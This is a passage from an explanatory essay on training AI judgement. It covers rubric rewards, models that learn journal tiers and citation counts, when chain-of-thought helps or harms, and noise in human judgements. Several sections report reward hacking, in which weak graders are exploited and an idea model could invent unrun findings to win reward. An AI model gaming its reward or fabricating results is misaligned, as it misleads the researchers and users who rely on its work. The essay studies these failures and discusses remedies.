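However, adding up criteria can reward the wrong answer. Gunjal and colleagues give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, sending the patient to hospital, along with three important and two optional ones. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 2.7 out of 3.7, or 73%. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 27%.

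*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in practice. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The main-decision score rose to 36.8 when the training criteria were grouped and an answer had to meet a whole group to earn any credit, but this was still well below the untrained model's score. A language model did the scoring throughout. On writing tasks, model graders with no rubric nearly always favoured the trained model, so the harm does not appear everywhere.

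More accurate grading does not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training. The three models favoured the answers from after training on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the earlier answers on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and very little went to penalising errors or padding.

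Better criteria would help, but experts can write down only the standards they can put into words, which the nurses caring for newborns could not do at first. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a creative work may be good in a way nobody anticipated when choosing the criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, suggests that weighing, judgement and persuasiveness may also be hard to assess with criteria fixed in advance.

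### Learning from where research was published

Editors leave a record of their choices even when they cannot explain them. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used this record to train models to judge research ideas. Individual reviewers are inconsistent, but a model fitted to thousands of publication decisions can average out some of that inconsistency, as Goldberg did by averaging the clinicians' ratings.

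They worked in eight social sciences, using the following procedure:

1. Specialists sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, they sorted 19 journals.
2. A language model summarised each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words. The pitch covered the research question, the gap in existing knowledge, the approach and the claimed contribution, but left out the results, the authors and the journal.
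3. The researchers fine-tuned models to read a pitch and predict the journal's tier in a single word, without any written reasoning. They used 4,479 pitches in management and between 2,094 and 5,593 in each of the other fields.
4. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier. Guessing would therefore be right 25% of the time.

One pitch proposes to study whether job applicants seem less employable if they list video gaming on their CV than if they list volleyball. A reader has to judge whether this is a good question without knowing what the study found.

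In management, the researchers also recruited two panels of people to rate the 120 test pitches. The expert panel had 48 current editors and editorial board members, who gave 384 ratings, about three per pitch. The junior panel had 174 members, including doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who gave 2,530 ratings, about 21 per pitch. Eleven frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available in March 2026, judged the same pitches using written criteria for novelty and usefulness.

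| Evaluator in management | Accuracy on four tiers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Expert editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Expert editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models, lowest to highest | 55.0% to 59.2% |

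The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, has only four billion parameters, and training it took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

The experts' vote covers only 89 pitches, because the researchers left out the 31 ties, whereas the fine-tuned models classified all 120. A vote among about three people also does little to cancel out individual errors. When Gong and colleagues drew junior panels as small as the expert ones, the juniors' accuracy fell from 40.8% to 36.1%. A larger expert panel might therefore have done better, but if larger panels helped experts only as much as they helped juniors, most of the 18-point gap would remain.

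### What the editors disagreed about

The experts hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to. Their kappa was 0.047, and the junior panel's was 0.032. If the experts used all four tiers equally often, a kappa of 0.047 would mean that two of them chose the same tier about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review that found a kappa of 0.17, which is also low.

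The experts agreed more on the order of the pitches. Two editors may agree that one idea is better than another even if one calls them "exceptional" and "strong" and the other calls them "strong" and "fair". The experts' agreement was 0.307 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that treats near misses as partial agreement. Seniority and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts were more accurate.

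The experts were also answering a slightly different question, because the survey asked them to rate the quality of the idea, while the answer key recorded where the finished article appeared. An editor who rated a pitch as exceptional would be marked wrong if a weaker journal had published the article, even if the idea was exceptional and the authors had carried it out badly. The fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples to predict the journal. Their lead shows that they predict which journal will publish an idea better than editors do, but it doesn't show that they judge ideas better.

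### Confidence and differences between fields

The fine-tuned models did well in every field, but much better in some than in others. The comparison column gives the best score of any model without fine-tuning.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
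| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The models were also more confident when they were right. Each model gives a probability to every tier, and Gong and colleagues took the highest as its confidence. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields, from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. A tenth is only 12 pitches in management and 20 in each other field, so the figure for any one field is rough. The experts' confidence was of little use by comparison, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale for correct ratings and 3.46 for incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

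Gong and colleagues propose using this confidence to sort submissions. A journal could quickly advance or reject the pitches that the model classified with high confidence and send the rest to reviewers. But the probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in management, gave probabilities that were off by about 36 percentage points on average. A journal would therefore have to check how often the model is right at each level of confidence before relying on its probabilities.

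### What the models may have learned

The differences between fields could reflect how consistently each discipline sorts its work, the explanation Gong and colleagues favour. Psychology articles follow strict conventions, whereas public administration has a flatter hierarchy of journals. Models could also be inferring the tier from the topic. The management list puts *Leadership Quarterly* in the fair tier, so a model could learn to answer "fair" whenever a pitch is about leadership, regardless of the idea's quality. Sociology's list includes some tourism and hospitality journals, which might also be easy to recognise by topic.

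Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would not have scored so close to chance if surface cues were enough. Trained models could still be using the shortcut, because untrained models had no way to learn which topics go with which tier in these particular lists. A better test would compare pitches on the same topic from journals in different tiers.

Other tests give mixed evidence. When the researchers cut the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, down from 55.0%, so it did not depend on the fuller description. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Even the shortened pitches revealed the topic. Models trained on management and tested on the other seven fields averaged only 32% to 38%, so most of what they had learned was specific to management, whether that was a standard of quality or a set of topics.

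### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Jingqi Tong and colleagues used a different record, citation counts. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Both papers came from the same subfield and about the same time, so that one would not win just because it was older or from a larger field. The model read the titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

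On 1,000 new pairs, the best trained model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so a model that always picked the first paper would have scored zero. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a frontier model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference could easily be chance. A majority vote among three other frontier models scored slightly higher than either, at 84.4%. Citation training therefore brought a much smaller model's judgement up to the level of frontier models, but not beyond it.

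The skill carried over to other papers and other measures. Accuracy was 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. The model also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference had received higher review scores. Those comparisons were easy because each paired a submission from the top tenth of ratings with one from the bottom tenth. Accuracy was only 70.6% on biology papers, which the training data did not include.

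Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the citation model to train another model to propose ideas. The idea model read a recent paper and wrote eight possible follow-ups, each with a title and an abstract. The citation model compared every pair of ideas, making 28 comparisons in total. An idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. This avoids having to rate ideas on an absolute scale.

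After training, the larger of two idea models beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Three frontier models voted on each comparison, and no humans took part. When the researchers repeated the process with a reward model that had not been trained on citations, the new ideas still won 73.0% of the time. An ordinary language model's predictions of what will attract citations were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement.

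### Why frontier models look weak in one study and strong in the other

Frontier models scored 31% on journal tiers, barely better than guessing, and up to 82% on citations. Much of the difference comes from the form of the question. The citation task only requires a model to choose the better of two papers, while naming a tier also requires it to know where the field draws the boundaries between tiers.

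Suppose a model internally scores four pitches, one from each tier, at 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10, in the correct order. If it labels anything above 5.5 "strong", it will give all four pitches the same label and get only one right, the same as guessing. But if it used those scores to compare the pitches two at a time, it would pick the better one in all six pairs.

The frontier models behaved much like this. Six of the eleven rated none of the 120 management pitches "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues gave models 300 pairs of management pitches instead, three frontier models chose the pitch from the higher tier between 74.0% and 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%. It led GPT-5.2 by 24 percentage points when assigning tiers, but by less than six when comparing pairs.

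Fine-tuning therefore seems to have mainly taught the models where the boundaries between tiers lie, while modestly improving how they ordered the pitches. The frontier models had little chance to learn these boundaries, because Gong and colleagues described the tiers in words but showed them no graded examples. They left examples out because they thought these would reflect things other than the quality of the idea. Trying other instructions did not close the gap, but a few dozen examples from each tier might have done more.

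The citation task was also easier in other ways. In each test pair, the more successful paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The models read abstracts, which usually report results, whereas the management pitches left the results out. Some of the papers, or later work citing them, may also have been in the frontier models' original training data.

### Prestige and fashion in the labels

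Journal tiers and citation counts are proxies for quality. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly run, the article was badly written or the wrong reviewers read it. If these problems are unrelated to the idea, they mostly lower the best score any model could reach and do not bias the model towards a particular kind of idea.

Systematic influences are more serious because a model can learn them. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Hiding authors' names does not remove the effect of prestige from the labels. If well-known groups get into top journals more easily, a model may learn to favour the topics and phrasing those groups prefer.

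Gong and colleagues consider citations a worse proxy than journal tier. Citations build up over years, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection with 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic and came from the same subfield and the same three months. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs, so the model had not simply learned to recognise well-known authors or institutions.

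The effect of fashion is harder to remove, because some topics attract more citations than others even among papers from the same subfield and month. The citation model correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting structured information from text, and its output listed "brand power" among the reasons. It also correctly chose a report on a leading language model over a paper with formal proofs of correctness, because fewer people work on formal proofs. These are good predictions of citations, but a funder would not want to reject a project because its topic was unpopular.

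Fashions and standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 test, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at top journals. They recommend retraining the models regularly. But if journals used the models to reject submissions, the models would influence their own future training data. Unpopular kinds of ideas would appear less often in good journals, and the next model would be even more likely to reject them.

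How much this matters depends on the goal. An author choosing where to submit wants to predict the journal's decision, including its prejudices, so the tier is the right label. A funder looking for ideas that will work needs to know how closely tier or citations track success, which neither study measured. The citation model's success with review scores is some evidence that it learned more than what becomes famous, but reviewers may favour the same fashionable topics that attract citations.

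### When a model learns to exploit the score

A proxy that works well for sorting existing papers may stop working once it becomes a reward. The idea model is trained to write proposals that the citation model scores highly, whereas the papers in the citation dataset were not written for that purpose. This training favours higher-scoring proposals, whether their ideas are better or only sound better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways that do not serve the intended goal.

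Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops when a weak model grader applies a rubric. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The grader typically erred by giving full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which graders reward empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content is missing.

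The weak grader's score kept rising throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, the model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving. A better grader therefore reduces this exploitation, but it cannot correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

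The idea model had an obvious opportunity to exploit its reward by inventing impressive findings. It was told to write the title and abstract of a finished paper, so its abstracts reported successful experiments that nobody had run, as did the untrained model's. Unlike a real researcher, it did not have to support bold claims with results. If the citation model favoured abstracts with impressive findings, training would encourage the idea model to invent more of them.

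The evaluation might have missed this. The frontier models that compared the finished ideas received the same instructions as the citation model, to decide which paper would have more citations. Using different models guards against tricks that work on only one, but not against a weakness they share. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro favoured the trained model's proposal partly because it was "better-branded". The trained model's 81.5% win rate may reflect better ideas, better presentation or both. The experiment by Si and colleagues is a reason for caution, because reviewers preferred a language model's ideas until other researchers had carried them out.

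Developers have several partial remedies. They can combine several reward models, so that an output has to score well on all of them, or stop training when a stronger grader's scores stop improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, which makes it harder to tailor answers to the list. For research ideas, developers could ask for a question and a plan without any results, as in the management pitches. None of these replaces a check against the real goal. Carrying out ideas, as Si and colleagues arranged, is far too slow to use as a reward but feasible for a small sample. A developer could test a few ideas from each stage of training and stop if the ideas were no longer getting better, even if the score was still rising.

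## When reasoning in words helps a judgement and when it harms it

Tong and colleagues trained their citation model to write out its reasoning before choosing between two papers, while Gong and colleagues' journal models answer in a single word. Psychologists have studied a similar difference in people by asking some to put a judgement into words and letting others judge without comment.

### Jams, posters and faces

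In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students also analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.55 according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. The correlation was only about 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons.

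In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can focus attention on poor criteria, while rating many features can make the options seem more alike.

Experts may be a poor guide to which jam a student should enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead measured people's own later satisfaction. Students who explained their preferences before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who had not.

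If people collecting training data ask editors to justify each rating, the ratings may change, and a model trained on them would learn how editors judge when they have to explain themselves.

Describing something can also make it harder to recognise, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described the face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs later.

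Other researchers sometimes struggled to reproduce this, and one critic suggested that journals had published only the successes. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna and colleagues (2014) had many laboratories repeat the experiment to a plan fixed in advance. In the first round, participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Describing the face lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. The second round returned to the original timing, in which participants waited 20 minutes, described the robber and then saw the line-up, and the description lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points.

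The effect is therefore real, but smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing. *Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014) notes that the two rounds differed in both the wait before the description and the wait after it, so comparing them can't show which wait matters. Describing a face may get people into the habit of checking features one at a time, and that habit may wear off. If so, reasoning in words does the most harm just before a judgement, which is when a model using chain of thought always does it.

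### Testing models on tasks where thinking harms people

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether chain of thought harms models on tasks that people do worse after thinking in words. The test adapted six experiments that had found this effect in people. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Task | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
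|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar | 94% | 63% |
| Matching a face to one of five photographs | 64% | 51% |
| Learning the labels of ten vehicles, with exceptions to the main rule | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting contradictory statements (one of three sets) | 53% | 94% |
| Estimating how much water to add to a cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats (sets with the clearest winner) | 80% | 87% |

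Chain of thought clearly hurt performance in the first three tasks. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested on the face task did worse with it, although one model's drop could be due to chance. On the grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before every answer, scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o answering directly.

The vehicle task shows how the harm can arise. One feature predicted the correct label for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could get every label right by remembering which label went with each colour. GPT-4o did this by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it levelled off at about 80%, the accuracy of a rule based on that one feature. The correct labels were in the text it was given, but it kept going back to the rule in its reasoning.

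Liu and colleagues expected chain of thought to harm performance only on tasks where the cause of people's difficulty also applied to models. People choosing a flat had seen dozens of facts for a second each and had to rely on memory, whereas a model can reread every fact and add them up. In the contradiction task, most models scored close to chance without chain of thought, so it could hardly lower their scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the last three experiments for models may instead have removed whatever had caused the harm.

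Liu and colleagues' approach was still a good way to find failures. Their 50 comparisons included more losses, and larger ones, than 378 comparisons from an earlier review by Zayne Sprague and colleagues. That review had found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

### What newer models show

More recent models still do worse on some questions when they reason for longer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each. On questions about what someone means or intends, GPT-5.4 gained 27 points and Opus 4.6 gained 33. But GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions with misleading wording. Each category has only five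 questions, so a single question can change a category's score by 20 points.

People often judge intuitively what others believe, want or feel, an ability called theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Nanxu Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Some of the comparisons paired a model that reasons at length with a similar model that doesn't. The reasoning model did better in every pair on one benchmark and worse in every pair on another.

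The third benchmark, HiToM, uses stories in which characters move objects and sometimes lie. The hardest questions are about what one character thinks another thinks, and so on through four levels. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 56% without reasoning and 48% with it, but 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and made it answer.

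A limit on output length may explain part of this. Nanxu Gong and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. Errors by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of its answers may have been cut off. Stopping a model early and making it answer would help by avoiding the cut-off, even if long reasoning itself did no harm.

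Some reasoning was better than none in several of these tests. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 67% to 72%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a result by Wu and colleagues that the best length may shrink as models improve.

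These tasks all have right answers. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested questions with no settled answer, including one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. One example is how to decide which of two medically identical patients gets the only ventilator, a 35-year-old single parent or a 65-year-old senior physician. Bogdan, who works at the company Evolutionairy AI, fixed the prediction and the analysis before collecting 7,875 responses from seven models. The models answered with no written reasoning, with about three, seven or fifteen steps, or with no limit on steps.

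Longer reasoning lowered scores on the unsettled questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), but did not lower them on comparison questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized models, weaker and uncertain in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Scores for open-ended dilemmas also depend on what the scorer counts as a good answer, so a long answer that ends undecided may lose marks even if the considerations are evenly balanced.

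### Two ways to train scientific taste

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model on the management journals, with written reasoning before its answer. It put 40.3% of pitches in the right tier, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the models trained to give the tier directly. They suggest that editors' standards are tacit, so models learn them more easily from examples than from stated reasons. The model's reasoning sometimes supported a different tier from the one it gave, and its accuracy fell sharply in those cases. When the two matched, its accuracy was close to that of the directly trained models. However, the mismatches may have been more common on difficult pitches.

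Tong and colleagues' best citation model, by contrast, improved by 13 points with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. That gain compares the model before and after training, so it shows that a model can learn to predict citations while writing out its reasoning, but not whether the writing helped.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer consistently. Because the model had to choose the same paper in both orders, random answers would score 25%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, which suggests that it usually chose by position. Part of its rise to 61.9% must have come from unlearning that habit. The larger models began with much higher scores, so this probably explains less of their improvement.

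The form of the answer also matters in reinforcement learning. If a choice between two papers earns no reward, the other paper must be the right one. If the answer "strong" earns no reward, three tiers remain, and the model finds out which is right only if it happens to try it. A model that starts out avoiding the lowest tier, "limited", as many frontier models did, may rarely discover when that tier is correct. Direct fine-tuning supplies the correct tier for every pitch. Tong and colleagues also had about 160 times as many training examples.

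The labels also differ. Much of what attracts citations is easy to put into words, such as a popular topic or a method that many people can use, and these things appeared in the citation model's reasoning. The boundaries between journal tiers are largely conventions that a model has to learn from examples.

That would explain why more reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 either. Across 1,520 pitches from all eight fields, it scored 31.2% with high reasoning and 32.3% with reasoning turned off. Because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, the result is only weak evidence about whether reasoning can make a good intuitive judgement worse.

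To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same papers, one with pairs and the other with tiers. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison for gambles and found no detectable difference in accuracy.

### Models built to answer at once

Some companies now sell or release models designed to judge without writing anything. TypeSafe AI calls them "System One models", after Kahneman's name for fast thinking. It released the first, Jev, but has not disclosed its design. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) describe an open alternative from their own company, AgentBull.

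A user gives Bongard a situation, one or more questions and the possible answers to each. One part of the model reads the situation once, and a second part scores the answers to each question. The model returns a probability for each answer. Short requests take about 36 milliseconds, and 32 questions about the same situation take 221 milliseconds. AgentBull reports 78% accuracy on 23,900 decisions in a benchmark called DecisionBench, fourth among 61 systems.

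Ding and colleagues cite Wilson and Schooler as a reason to want a model like Bongard, which judges quickly, but their results mainly show that it is fast and low-cost. Much of its training used questions with exact answers, which programs had generated and checked. Its fast judgement also led to errors that a step of logic would fix. After the first stage of training, Bongard answered only 44.8% of questions correctly when the researchers restated them as their logical opposites. Further training on reworded questions raised this to 71.1%.

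The journal models are better evidence that a model can judge well without reasoning in words, since they also answer immediately and they outperformed a model that reasoned first. Neither kind of model gives reasons that the user can examine. An editor could check how often such a model had been right, but could not learn from it why it rejected a particular pitch.

### Learning from reasons

Words can also help during training, even if a model does not reason aloud when it later makes a decision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied how to make older Claude models behave well in situations unlike those they had trained on. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's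 statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

This is nearly the opposite of the journal result, where examples worked better than reasoning. One likely explanation is that the two projects had different goals for training. Gong and colleagues mainly wanted accurate predictions within each field, and their management models barely worked in other fields. Kutasov and colleagues wanted good behaviour to carry over to new situations, and a principle can apply to a case that resembles none of the examples.

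Anthropic had also already written down what it wanted, but nobody has described a "strong" management article well enough to reproduce editors' decisions. The advice, documents and stories differed from the test-like cases in more than their stated reasons, so the experiments do not show how much the reasons contributed.

### Which judgements gain from words

Reasoning in words helps most when a problem breaks into checkable steps and the text contains everything those steps need, as in finding a contradiction or adding up the features of four flats. It harms a judgement when the words leave out what the judgement depends on, as a description of a face does, or when it leads someone to apply a neat rule and overlook its exceptions. If the missing information is a convention or how much weight a person gives each factor, it can be learned from examples but not from more reasoning.

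Reasoning in words can help with one part of a triage decision and harm another. Once a clinician has decided how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, a model can work out step by step which patients to refer, but reasoning will not show what that ratio should be. For the thief and the bystander, a long chain of thought can produce good arguments for treating either one first, and the model's final choice may depend on which argument came last. A developer who wants to predict a particular medic's decisions could let the model reason about the injuries and the protocol, but use the medic's past decisions to estimate how much weight the medic gives to moral merit. Testing the model on decisions it has not seen, using no reasoning, a little reasoning and a lot, would show how much to allow.

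## What to do when competent people disagree

A developer who collects decisions from several medics will find that some of the decisions conflict. The medics may hold different values, or one of them may have been tired. Averaging the decisions improves the data when the conflict comes from a lapse of attention, but when it comes from different values, averaging can produce a policy that none of the medics holds.

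### Level, pattern and occasion

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgement into three parts. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises them. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one court generally gives longer sentences for bank robbery than another. Pattern noise comes from people's individual reactions to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements from one time to the next.

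Suppose two medics rate the thief and the bystander for priority, from 0 to 100, on two different days.

| | Thief | Bystander | Medic's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 72, then 68 | 60, then 64 | 66 |
| Medic B | 48, then 52 | 60, then 56 | 54 |

The overall average is 60, and so is the average for each casualty. The variation around it breaks down as follows:

- **Level:** the medics' averages are 6 points above and below 60, which contributes 6², or 36.
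- **Pattern:** medic A averages 66 but gives the thief 70 and the bystander 62, a difference of 4 points each way. Medic B is also 4 points off, in the opposite directions. This contributes 4², or 16.
- **Occasion:** every rating is 2 points from that medic's average for that casualty, which contributes 2², or 4.

The total is 56, the variance of the eight ratings. Level noise is the largest part, but it doesn't affect whom either medic treats first, because medic A is more generous to both casualties. It would matter if the two medics rated different casualties for the same queue. The whole disagreement about whom to treat first comes from the pattern. On both days, medic A puts the thief first and medic B puts the bystander first. The second day's ratings are needed to tell this pattern from a passing mood, but they don't show whether it is a quirk or a principle.

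### An audit of insurance underwriters

Kahneman and colleagues measured this kind of variation at an insurance company. Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that in a noise audit, people who do the same job judge the same realistic cases and give each a number. The auditor can measure the spread of the answers without knowing the correct ones. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) gives the measure as the difference between two people's figures divided by their average.

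Executives at an insurance company expected its underwriters, who set the price of a policy, to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Entrepreneur illustrates this with two underwriters who set premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, a difference of $7,200, or 55% of the $13,100 average. Claims adjusters at the company differed by 43%. Kahneman also told McKinsey Quarterly about an investment firm whose analysts differed by 44% when they made valuations from the same data.

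The audit treats all this variation as a fault because the company wants to charge the same price for the same risk. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman accepts that diversity of opinion is often desirable elsewhere. Readers of a poem, for example, don't need to agree about it. But variation can be unwanted even when there is no right answer. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Nobody can look up the correct sentence, but it seems unfair for years of a person's life to depend on who hears the case. A hospital might similarly want its medics to give moral merit the same weight, so that treatment doesn't depend on who is on duty.

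### The same patients on another day

Moral judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked online participants, mostly in the United States, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order. Three were easy, and three were meant to divide people.

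In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but switched 12% to 14% of the time on the divisive ones. Only five people never changed their answer to a repeated pair. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of switching on divisive pairs at around 10% to 18%.

Carelessness is a poor explanation. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Unusual answers also took longer than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair. People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. Evidence accumulation models predict both results for close calls.

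Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice between two similar patients matters to those patients even if the person deciding is indifferent. Developers also can't simply leave out close calls, because they reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another. Voting doesn't remove the problem either. Responses to one pair split 52.9% to 47.1%, and a survey on a single day could well have produced the other winner.

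Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each session's model was fitted to at most 60 choices, while the models used to compare people were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time, so some of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting models to so few choices.

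Repeating some cases, as in policy capturing, also shows how well any model could predict a person's answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a later section explains it.

### Mistakes and points of view

A medic who gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, for example because they have misunderstood the protocol. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates four sources of disagreement: cases that are hard for everyone, people who are generally stricter or less reliable, momentary lapses, and stable differences in how people interpret a case. Of these, a developer might want to preserve the stable differences in interpretation.

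Chew and colleagues tested their approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators, the people who label training data, decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label probably made a mistake, either when labelling or when reviewing. An annotator who stands by a label that others reject may read the sentences differently.

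Labels on ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus as labels on other pairs, but about a third lower odds of later being rejected by the people who gave them. This fits the idea that people had coherent readings of the ambiguous sentences. The first result is partly circular, though, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

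They conclude that individual points of view explain the disagreement better than a single truth with errors around it, but their figures give this only mixed support. When they analysed who accepted whose labels, the largest source of variation was how strict each reviewer was (a variance of 1.16), followed by differences between the sentences (0.94). The tendency of particular annotators to accept each other's labels, which would suggest a shared view, had a variance of only 0.23. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

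Developers could copy the review without adopting the statistics. Some weeks after medics make their decisions, developers could show them a set of anonymous decisions that includes their own. They could then treat a disagreement as a real difference of view only if both sides still defend their answers.

### Voting, and weighting the voters

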